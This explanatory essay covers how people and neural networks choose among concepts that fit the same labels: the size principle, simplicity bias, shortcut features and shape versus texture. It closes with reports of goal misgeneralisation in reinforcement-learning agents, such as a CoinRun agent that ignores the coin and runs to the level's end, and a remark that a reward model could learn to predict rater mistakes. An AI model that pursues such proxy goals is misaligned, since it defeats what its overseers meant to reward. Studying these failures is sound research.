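Suppose there are 10 possible dalmatians and 100 possible dogs. A particular dalmatian has a 1/10 chance of being picked as an example if the word means "dalmatian" and a 1/100 chance if it means "dog", so it favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1. Three dalmatians favour it by 1,000 to 1.

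The prior may favor "dog" instead. Suppose the learner considers only these two meanings and initially thinks "dog" is 20 times as likely as the other, because everyday nouns more often name categories of that breadth. The table shows the probability this learner gives to a poodle being a fep.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Likelihood ratio, "dalmatian" to "dog" | Poodle is a fep, if the speaker picked random feps | Poodle is a fep, if the learner picked the dalmatians |
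|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 67% | 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 17% | 95% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2% | 95% |

In the last column, the learner walks through a park, points only at dalmatians and asks whether each one is a fep. The answer is always yes, as it would be under either meaning, so both likelihoods are 1 and the prior does not change. The learner sees the same three labelled dogs in both columns but draws opposite conclusions.

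In the example of the 64 rules, kindness, smiles and praise always occurred together. More such scenes eliminate none of the rules, but under the size principle they can still shift a learner's confidence. The rule "the act is kind" covers four of the eight possible cases, while "all three features are present" covers one. A learner who takes ten good scenes for random draws from the good cases will therefore favour the narrower rule by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, and will conclude that a kind act without a smile or praise isn't good. The rules for kindness and smiles stay tied because each covers four cases.

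That calculation treats all eight cases as equally common. If the learner rarely encounters kind acts without smiles, their absence from the examples is expected even under the broader rule, so it is only weak evidence for the narrow one. The result therefore depends on how common the learner believes each case is, as well as on the labels.

### Experiments with new words

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the account on 22 students, who helped a puppet that spoke a foreign language find the objects it wanted. Each student saw one or three examples of a new word, then picked out the other things it named from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Sets of three examples came from a narrow kind (three dalmatians), an everyday category (three different dogs) or a broad category (a dalmatian, a toucan and a pig).

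In a later experiment, 36 children aged three and four did a similar task with toys, answering yes or no for ten objects. The table gives the share of test objects that each group extended the word to. "Everyday category" means objects such as the other dogs, and "broad category" means objects such as the other animals.

| Examples of the word | Adults, everyday category | Adults, broad category | Children, everyday category | Children, broad category |
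|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three from one everyday category | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from one broad category | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After seeing two more dalmatians labeled with the word, adults extended it to other dogs 16% of the time, down from 76%, even though the new examples were still consistent with the word meaning "dog". This drop is hard to explain with simple associative models. The features of dogs and the features of dalmatians both appear with the word in every example, so a learner that tracks only those correlations has no reason to prefer one set to the other.

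The result also shows that the children did more than count labels. They heard the word three times in both conditions, but narrowed its meaning only when the experimenter named three separate toys once each. They did not narrow it in the one-object condition, where she named the same toy three times.

In a separate study, Xu and Tenenbaum varied who chose the examples. In one condition, the experimenter picked three similar objects and named them. In the other, she picked the first and offered the child a sticker for finding two more examples, and children tended to choose similar objects to be safe. Both adults and preschoolers interpreted the word narrowly in the first condition and broadly in the second, as the calculation predicts.

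This matters for evaluators because many of their labels resemble the second condition. A picture appears and a shock follows or doesn't, but nobody has drawn the picture at random from the dangerous things. People who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge answers that already exist. A learner that took this into account would have no reason to prefer a concept just because it is small. That might help explain why people's fear spread to vegetables in the shock experiment with various fruits, though not why it survived labels that marked the vegetables as safe.

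All dalmatians are dogs, but other rival concepts overlap only partly, as chairs and wooden things do. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell (2002), who showed people an irregular lump of an unfamiliar material. People tended to take a new word for it as the name of the material. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they took the word to refer to the shape instead. On the Bayesian account, the matching shapes would be a strange coincidence if the word named only a material. Correlates such as smiles also overlap only partly with the intended concept, so a learner could infer one merely because it is more specific.

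It remains uncertain how general the size principle is. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and colleagues (2017) described its standing as a law of generalisation as "far from conclusive".

### Simple concepts are easier to learn

The size principle has to be combined with a prior to explain how people generalise. Suppose a computer has picked a mathematical concept and offers 60, 80, 10 and 30 as examples from the numbers 1 to 100. "Multiples of ten" has ten members, and "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" has eight. The size principle favours the second by $(10/8)^4$, or about 2.4 to 1. Anyone who still guesses "multiples of ten" must have given the second concept a much lower prior.

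Simplicity is one possible source of such priors. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, used cartoon amoebas to test how simplicity affects learning. The amoebas' nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number, with two possible values for each feature. The 215 participants studied "species" defined by logical rules, which came in 41 types. For each species, participants saw every possible amoeba together on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified the amoebas one at a time.

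Feldman measured a rule's *Boolean complexity*, which is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". If round and square are the only shapes, "large and round, or large and square" shortens to "large", which has a complexity of 1. In the earlier example, "the act is kind" has a complexity of 1, "at least one feature is present" has 3, "at least two" has 5, and "an odd number" has 10.

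Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples". Together, the two factors explained about half of the variance in performance, which is strong for such a simple measure but leaves a lot unexplained.

The match between Feldman's complexity values and the difficulty people have with rules is weaker than it first seemed. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared six types of rule. People found type I easiest, then II, then III, IV and V about equally hard, and VI hardest. Feldman measures a rule's complexity by how many times its shortest formula mentions a feature, and he gives the six types values of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match that order exactly. But he found the formulas with an approximate method that missed some shorter ones. A type III rule such as "kind and smiling, or not kind and praised" mentions features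 only four times, and type IV, which includes "at least two features", needs five mentions. The corrected values are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still roughly follow the order of difficulty, but types II and III now have the same complexity even though people find type II easier.

Feldman's participants also saw every case with its label, so only one concept fitted. Their accuracy shows which concepts are hard to learn, but not whether people choose the simplest when several fit. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* suggests that they may. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended the finding about difficulty to a wide range of two-dimensional categories, using a measure based on how briefly each category can be described. In *The logic of human learning* (2000), a commentary on the amoeba experiments, the psychologist Nick Chater called their result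 important but noted how restricted its domain was.

The preference for simple rules can also conflict with the preference for narrow ones. "The act is kind" has a complexity of 1, and "all three features are present" has a complexity of 3. If each extra mention of a feature makes a rule a tenth as probable before any examples are seen, the prior favours kindness by 100 to 1. Three examples with all three features favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1, which is not enough to overcome the prior. A fourth raises this to 256 to 1, and the learner switches to the narrow rule. Neural networks also have simplicity biases, but a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person.

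### Causing harm and letting it happen

A parent who scolds a child for breaking a vase could be enforcing either of two rules. An *act-based* rule forbids breaking things. A *consequence-based* rule also forbids letting them get broken, for example by watching a vase roll off a table. Every violation of the first rule also violates the second, so the rules are nested like "dalmatian" and "dog".

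Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that the size principle can explain why people distinguish between doing and allowing. If half of all violations of a wider rule against both consist in letting something happen, four scoldings that all concern things the child did favour a narrower rule against doing alone by $2^4$, or 16 to 1. The two main rival explanations appeal to emotional reactions and to an innate moral grammar.

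Children seem to get the kind of evidence this account needs. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) describes a collection of recorded conversations that suggests adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do.

*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments in which participants saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. Those who had seen people cause a harmful outcome inferred that the rule prohibited only actions. They applied it to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome. Participants extended the rule to omissions only if their examples included omissions.

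Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example was enough for participants to infer the narrow, act-based rule. The size principle alone predicts a weaker preference, since under the assumption above one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Participants therefore probably expected rules to be act-based before they saw any examples.

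Ayars and Nichols propose that this expectation is an *overhypothesis*, a belief about what rules are generally like that people form by learning many particular rules, though it could instead be innate. In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones before seeing a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than one. In the third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

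These results show that experience can change the expectation within a single session, but not that the expectation originally came from experience, since an innate expectation could also be adjustable. Either way, what a person learns from a new label depends on the rules they already know.

The same reasoning applies to whom a rule protects or binds. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue from experiments and computational models that people can learn rules limited to one group by ordinary statistical inference, without a deep-rooted tribal bias. If all the known violations fit a rule about group members, that rule makes them more probable than a broader rule would. A child could therefore reason well from the examples and still learn a value that applies only to the group.

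People also treat consensus as evidence of how widely a rule applies. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that participants used consensus to infer whether a moral claim was true universally or only relative to some group.

### Who chooses the hypotheses?

Critics can object that a Bayesian model's predictions depend on what the modeller builds into it. Xu and Tenenbaum built their set of hypotheses from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. They collected these ratings after the word task and told the students to rely on the aspects that had mattered in that task. The model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.89. Adding a preference for everyday categories, with its strength adjusted to fit the data, raised this to 0.99. For the children, the same addition didn't help.

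The moral experiments depend on similar choices by the researchers, who supplied a narrow rule and a wide one. The account also assumes that learners already have concepts such as agent, cause and intention. It explains how they choose between "causing" and "allowing", but a learner without that distinction could not learn either rule this way.

Part of the reply is that every learner needs such assumptions. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects had the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set containing exactly the examples seen, and the learner would never generalise. This supports using unequal priors, though not any particular ones.

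A better defence is that some predictions hold across many choices of prior. For any prior that gives both "dalmatian" and "dog" some weight, seeing more dalmatians should shift belief towards "dalmatian" if they were chosen at random, but not if the learner chose them. The experiments found both patterns. When Xu and Tenenbaum removed the size principle from their model but kept the same priors, it no longer narrowed a word's meaning properly after three examples.

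Modellers can also generate hypotheses mechanically. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) used a grammar that combines basic features into logical rules, so they didn't have to pick the rules one by one. But modellers still have to choose the features and the grammar, and that choice affects which rules are short, as with Nelson Goodman's "grue". Bayesian models are therefore much better at predicting how a learner will choose among a known set of concepts than which concepts the learner will have.

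### Knowing a rule and caring about it

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that people can learn what a rule covers without understanding its purpose. Someone who knows the purpose can extend the rule to new cases that serve that purpose and see where the rule fails. If a law lets men vote but not women, a learner can infer its scope perfectly from examples. But a learner who asks what the law is for will struggle to find a purpose that applies to men but not women, and may conclude that the law should change.

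May makes a related point about Americans' growing acceptance of gay people, which occurred across many age groups and religious denominations. He argues that many people already loved a child or friend who then came out, and could no longer reject similar relationships without being inconsistent. This change doesn't look like learning a rule from a sample of violations. A modeller could add purposes and a demand for consistency to the Bayesian account, but would then have to specify which purposes learners consider, so the objection about hypotheses would apply again.

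The experiments also do not show whether people come to care about the rules they infer. A participant can correctly say that someone broke a made-up rule and feel nothing about it. Nichols himself proposed in *Norms with feeling* (2002) that telling moral rules from mere conventions requires both knowledge of what is prohibited and an emotional mechanism. In that paper's experiment, people treated disgusting violations, such as spitting at the table, more like moral violations than like breaches of convention.

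His later book, *Rational Rules* (2021), responds to the worry about motivation by arguing that a basic form of representing a rule automatically motivates people to follow it, because people are built to follow rules in general. If so, a child who infers a rule gains some motive to obey it without a separate reward. But a motive to obey a rule differs from concern for what the rule protects, so a child who has learned only "don't break vases" has no reason from that rule to catch a falling vase.

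People's judgements also depend on more than rules. Most people think it permissible to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of it to save five. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found a similar difference in versions of these dilemmas with little emotional force, which suggests that rules contribute to the difference. In another experiment, people distinguished between an act that broke a moral rule and one that was wrong all things considered. Nichols and Mallon think the overall verdict also draws on emotions and on costs and benefits, so two people who have inferred the same rule may still disagree about what to do.

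## Do neural networks prefer the simpler concept, and simpler in what sense?

Feldman measured a rule's simplicity by counting every mention of a feature in its shortest formula. That count doesn't include how well the rule fits the labels, which matters when a simple correlate matches most of them and a more complicated concept matches all of them. Researchers who study neural networks often measure both simplicity and fit in bits, which puts them on one scale.

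### Paying for a rule in bits

Imagine two people with the same pile of chatbot answers. One of them also has the labels, "good" or "bad", and wants to send them to the other in as short a message as possible. She can send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The principle of *minimum description length* favours the rule that makes the whole message shortest:

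$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the rule} + \text{bits for the labels, given the rule}$$

Suppose a correlate, such as a warm tone, takes 10 bits to state and predicts 90% of the labels, while the intended concept, kindness, takes 100 bits and predicts all of them. An efficient code based on the correlate uses $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits for each label it predicts correctly and $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32$ bits for each one it gets wrong, an average of about 0.469 bits per label. Stating the correlate and encoding $N$ labels then takes about $10 + 0.469N$ bits, while kindness takes 100 bits for any $N$. Kindness gives the shorter total after about $90/0.469 \approx 192$ examples.

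The switch comes later the better the correlate fits:

| Labels the correlate predicts | Bits per example for its errors | Examples before kindness is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 125 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 192 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 1,100 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 7,900 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

In the last row, the correlate stays 90 bits ahead no matter how many examples of the same kind are added, and only cases where the concepts diverge can close the gap.

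This is the Bayesian calculation from the dalmatian example in another form. A rule that takes $L$ bits corresponds to a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, and the shortest message corresponds to the highest posterior. But the size principle doesn't apply here, because the message encodes only the labels, not the choice of examples.

Careless raters delay the switch. If their mistakes mean that kindness predicts only 95% of the labels, while warmth still predicts 90%, kindness saves just 0.18 bits per example and needs 493 examples to make up for its extra length. With even more data, a third, still longer rule that also predicts the raters' mistakes could do best.

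### Coloured digits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch between features when this arithmetic predicts they will. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one experiment the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour, red or green, gave it 75% of the time. By this arithmetic, the networks should use colour when trained on few examples and shape when trained on many.

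To make that prediction precise, the researchers estimated each rule's complexity in bits from how fast a network learns it. They scrambled every feature but one, trained networks on larger and larger samples, and added up the extra bits needed to encode new labels before performance levelled off. For example, if a learner guesses blindly on 10 examples, at one bit each, and then makes no mistakes, its rule has an estimated complexity of 10 bits, compared with 100 bits if it needs 100 examples.

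Networks trained on the full images switched from colour to shape close to the predicted sample size. The researchers then varied how reliable the features were and how complicated one of them was. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, whereas an ideal compressor that must choose one feature would switch all at once.

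A second experiment shows how more data can do harm. Red meant "5 or higher" in half of the images and "below 5" in the other half, so colour alone did not predict the label. A strip of pixels at the edge of each image showed which half it belonged to, but a network had to memorise 100 different strips to use them. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels. Strip and colour together therefore predicted even the wrong labels, while shape could predict at most 85% of all labels. As the training set grew, the networks relied more on shape for a while, then switched to strip and colour. A reward model could in principle do the same if something in the answers predicts when raters make mistakes.

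The close match is less surprising than it sounds, because the "bits" come from the learning curves of the same kind of network whose behavior they predict. But each curve was measured on one feature alone, so the curves might not have predicted which feature a network learns when several fit the training examples. The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers, because the method requires training a network from scratch for every point on the curve.

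### What else "simple" can mean

Marty and colleagues treat "short to describe" and "quick to learn" as nearly the same property, but Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on what simplicity means. Some researchers call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes, others if a small network can learn it, and others if it can be read off an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree closely outside specially constructed problems. Four meanings are most useful for predicting what an evaluator will track: a simple concept may have a short description, be learned early, be easy to extract from the input, or correspond to a large share of the network's possible parameter settings.

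Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made the bias famous with an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between classes. Each training image stacked two pictures, with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class and a 1 above a truck in the other. Either half was enough to identify the class. After training, randomizing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomizing the vehicles barely changed it. The networks had learned to tell 0 from 1 and ignored the vehicles. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed images solved the problem.

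In some of their artificial datasets, the simplest feature was less reliable than the complex ones, but networks still relied on it alone. This fits poorly with the idea that networks are ideal compressors. Networks learned the complex features quickly when nothing simpler was available, so describing those features should have taken fewer bits than their extra accuracy saved.

Later results on stacked images are mixed. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used ten classes and again found that the network relied mainly on the digits. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest directions in the networks' weights and found that networks generally do learn features of the photographs. Both could be right if a network encodes the photograph but bases its answer mainly on the digit.

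### The feature that gets there first

One explanation for this behaviour is that learning one feature first reduces the error that would drive the network to learn the others. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked this out for networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For an example the network classifies correctly with a margin of $m$, the training signal is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at 2, and about 0.007 at 5. So once a quickly learned feature has brought the margin to 5, the remaining features get about one seventy-fifth of the signal they would have had at the start.

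Features in a neural network compete to reduce the training error, as cues do under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The network comes to rely on the feature that reduces the error fastest.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line couldn't quite separate the crescents, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for preventing overfitting didn't restore the curved boundary. They also proved, for very wide networks with two classes and two interacting features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

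The proposed remedy penalises the size of the network's outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the error disappears. With this penalty, the curved boundary returned. In an evaluator, such a penalty would help the intended concept gain influence alongside a correlate, but it would also help every other slowly learned feature.

### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that studies of this kind often mix up. A feature's *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Each example in their artificial data contained two features, and they could make one more available by amplifying its signal. They compared each network with an ideal statistical classifier, because it is often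 sensible to rely on a correlate to some extent.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was right 85% of the time and the other feature was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the amplified feature, while networks without nonlinear units were almost unbiased. The team also proved a version of this difference for a simplified model of two-layer networks.

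In images, size had a similar effect to amplification. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, a standard image network relied on the larger shape, even if its colour was the less reliable indicator. This may be why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at identifying the bird when the background was typical of a different kind of bird.

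One of their experiments closely resembles the example of kindness and smiles. The researchers trained networks to predict whether people had labeled a celebrity's face attractive, and varied how often smiling went with that label. The more often the two coincided in training, the worse the networks did on faces with only one of them, such as an attractive face without a smile. An ideal classifier would have been much less affected. Smiling was evidently the easier feature for the networks to extract in this dataset.

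Availability and predictivity may not be fully separable in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability in trained models rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label.

### Choosing the parameters at random

A network might also favour simple concepts before any training, because more of its possible parameter settings produce them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs give $2^7 = 128$ possible cases and $2^{128}$ possible rules, a larger version of the example with 64 surviving rules. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed. They measured a rule's complexity, $K$, by how short a compression method could make its list of 128 verdicts.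 The probability of getting a particular rule was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$.

The bias has to be this strong to keep complex rules from dominating, because the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows as about $2^K$. This growth cancels the fall in each rule's probability, so the network is about equally likely to compute a rule at each level of complexity. If each rule's probability fell only as $2^{-K/2}$, a simple rule would still be more likely than a complex one, but rules of complexity 100 would together be $2^{45}$ times as likely as rules of complexity 10.

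Mingard and colleagues tested how much the bias toward simple rules matters by weakening it. They used larger initial parameters, which make complex rules more common in networks with a certain kind of unit. They trained a strongly biased network and a weakly biased one on 64 of the 128 cases until neither made errors on them. $2^{64}$ rules fit those 64 cases, so an unbiased learner could only guess at the rest. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one when the true rule was simple, and both did badly when it was complex. Experiments with images of digits and objects showed the same pattern.

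For the small networks, random sampling also predicted quite well which rules ordinary training would find. This supports the view that much of the bias comes from the network's structure rather than the training method. But the researchers expect training to add biases of its own, particularly in large models. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that one such bias comes from keeping a network's weights small, a common part of training, which already favours functions that a short program can compute.

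### Short rules that networks find hard

*Parity* rules show most clearly that a rule can be simple in one sense but not in another. One such rule labels a 16-bit string "good" if an odd number of the bits in 8 particular positions are ones. There are 12,870 ways to choose the positions, so specifying them takes less than 14 bits, which makes the rule very simple when measured by description length. A few dozen random examples would almost always rule out every other choice of positions.

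Networks find this rule hard to learn because no single position or small group of positions helps predict the answer. In Paren's experiments, two kinds of network reliably learned the 16-bit rule from 8,000 examples. That is only about an eighth of the possible strings, so the networks had learned the rule and not just memorised the answers. When the strings have 22 bits, 11 of which matter, the rule's description is less than 6 bits longer, but the simpler kind of network, a multilayer perceptron, needed about ten times as many examples.

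Paren's other network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. On the same data, it handled noisy labels better than the perceptron did, but long strings worse. So the simplest rule can differ between two networks, not only between a network and a person. Part of that difference may come from the setup, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

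The amount of training matters as well as the amount of data. With 10,000 training steps, the transformer reached 76% on new 18-bit strings when trained on 8,000 different examples, but only 50% (chance) when trained on 80,000, because it had too few steps to fit the larger set. With ten times as many steps, it scored 100% after training on the larger set. The calculation that put the switch at 192 examples counts only bits, so it assumes the learner has enough training time to find the longer rule once that rule saves more bits than it adds.

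### Shape and texture

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and its texture nearly always agree. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues created diverging cases by giving one object's shape the texture of another, such as an aeroplane's outline with the texture of clocks. They scored each viewer, human or machine, by its *shape bias*:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape} + \text{answers that match the texture}}$$

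People chose the shape about 95% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose the texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). For several years, this difference was the best-known evidence that people and networks extract different concepts from the same kinds of picture.

The evidence that networks prefer texture to shape now looks weaker. The shape score ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that picks the shape 20 times, the texture 30 times and something else 50 times gets 0.4. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the picture than the shape did. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the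 texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training meant to teach them shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, and networks classified the same pictures. The researchers disrupted shape by cutting the pictures into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall outline and a fine one to disrupt local parts.

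| Share of original accuracy kept | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was removed. Training the same architecture with modern methods more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept when local shape was disrupted. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. The captions may not explain much of this, though, because another network of the same size trained without them kept 73% of its accuracy under the same disruption.

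The cues a network needed also varied with the subject matter. ResNet-50 networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Colour or texture often distinguishes the classes in those fields, so predictivity partly explains this difference.

These results count against a fixed preference for texture, but they don't fully replace the older test. Weakening a cue shows whether a viewer can manage without it, but not which cue the viewer follows when both are present and disagree. We need to know the latter to predict an evaluator's verdict on a diverging case. A viewer who recognises objects equally well from shape or texture would do well on every test in the table, but could still label the aeroplane made of clocks as either an aeroplane or a clock.

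Training can probably narrow the remaining gap. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on how human vision develops made networks rely on shape, though it measured this with the disputed score. However, none of these experiments gave people and networks the same training. The people already had a lifetime of seeing and handling objects, so the comparisons can't separate differences in inductive bias from differences in experience.

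### Grammar and the word "the"

Labelled text can also fit both a surface rule and a deeper one. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied RoBERTa, a language model that learns from ordinary text before it is trained for a particular task. They trained it to sort sentences into two classes, using labels that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was about the surface, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then tested it on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features made 20 such tasks.

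The researchers compared models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words with the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. When the labels fit both rules, the four models with less pretraining data mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public version often followed the grammatical rule, though not consistently. It usually did so when the competing cue was the word "the", even though that cue matched the labels perfectly.

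When the labels fitted only the grammatical rule, most of the models learned it, including many trained on little text, so a lack of grammatical concepts doesn't explain the difference. The models could represent the feature long before they favoured it. The competing cue also mattered, since most models ignored sentence length but readily used whether the words were in title case.

Warstadt and colleagues also measured how many diverging cases it took to change which rule a model followed. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted. The model trained on a billion words generally switched to the grammatical rule when the share rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the models trained on 10 million and 100 million words when it rose from 0.3% to 1%. The model trained on a million words never fully switched.

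Minimum description length gives a rough way to express these results in bits, though the researchers did not do so themselves. Among 10,000 training sentences, 10 exceptions add about 114 bits to the description length of the surface rule, 30 add about 295, and 100 add about 808. If the models were ideal compressors, the billion-word model would have needed between 114 and 295 more bits to encode the grammatical rule than the surface rule, and the next two models between 295 and 808 more. The public version would have needed about the same number of bits for each rule. The results combine 20 tasks and real networks aren't ideal compressors, so the only finding that deserves much trust is that models that had read more needed fewer extra bits for the grammatical rule.

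Warstadt and colleagues did not test people on these tasks, and RoBERTa is very small by current standards. Language models are now trained on far more text, so if the trend continues they should favour grammar more often. The study can't establish how far the trend continues or whether it extends to concepts such as kindness.

### One learner's short rule is another's long one

The length of a concept's description depends on the language used to describe it. For three features, "an odd number of features is present" takes 10 mentions of features in Feldman's language of "and", "or" and "not". If the language also has a basic word for "one or the other, but not both", three mentions are enough. Goodman similarly argued that whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on which words are treated as basic.

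The length of a rule's shortest description differs by at most a fixed amount between any two general-purpose programming languages, because one can always add a program that translates between them. If one rule makes more errors than another, enough data will outweigh that fixed amount, and learners with different languages will agree on the more accurate rule. But the translation program can easily be longer than the 90 bits that separated warmth from kindness. And if both rules fit every label, the choice depends entirely on how long each rule's description is in the learner's language.

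For a neural network, the "language" includes its architecture, its training method and whatever it has already learned. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that a rule's complexity depends on the learning algorithm, which can contain any amount of prior knowledge. They also suggest that earlier training on varied data reduces the number of bits needed to encode complex rules, as seems to have happened with RoBERTa. If earlier learning let the network encode kindness in 30 bits instead of 100, kindness would overtake the 90%-accurate correlate after 43 examples instead of 192. If kindness took fewer than 10 bits, it would be the simpler rule from the start, even against a correlate that fitted every label. Whether human values are in fact simple for any learner is a separate question.

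People and neural networks could learn different rules from the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles. Shah and colleagues trained networks from scratch, and telling a 0 from a 1 was much easier for those networks to learn than telling a car from a truck. An adult already has all four concepts and can state either rule in a few words, so an adult given the same images and labels might well sort by the vehicle.

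## What do AI agents pursue when two goals earned the same reward?

A classifier that relies on a correlate of the intended concept gives wrong answers when the two differ. An agent that does so also acts on the mistake, using the navigation skills it has learned to reach the wrong goal. Researchers have mostly studied this in video games and mazes, where they can train hundreds of agents and then rearrange the world so that pursuing one possible goal no longer achieves the other.

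### A coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the game for one of the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

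The agent's evaluator, or *critic*, learned to estimate how much reward would follow from the situation on the screen. Its *actor* chose the moves and learned from the critic's estimates. The critic valued the end of the level much more highly than other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 test episodes in which it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value being next to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An agent's behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to what its evaluator tracks.

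Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze with a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the area where the cheese could appear helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

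A correlate can also be a step towards the reward. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests and used up one key on each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than rewards.

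### Colour, shape and the random seed

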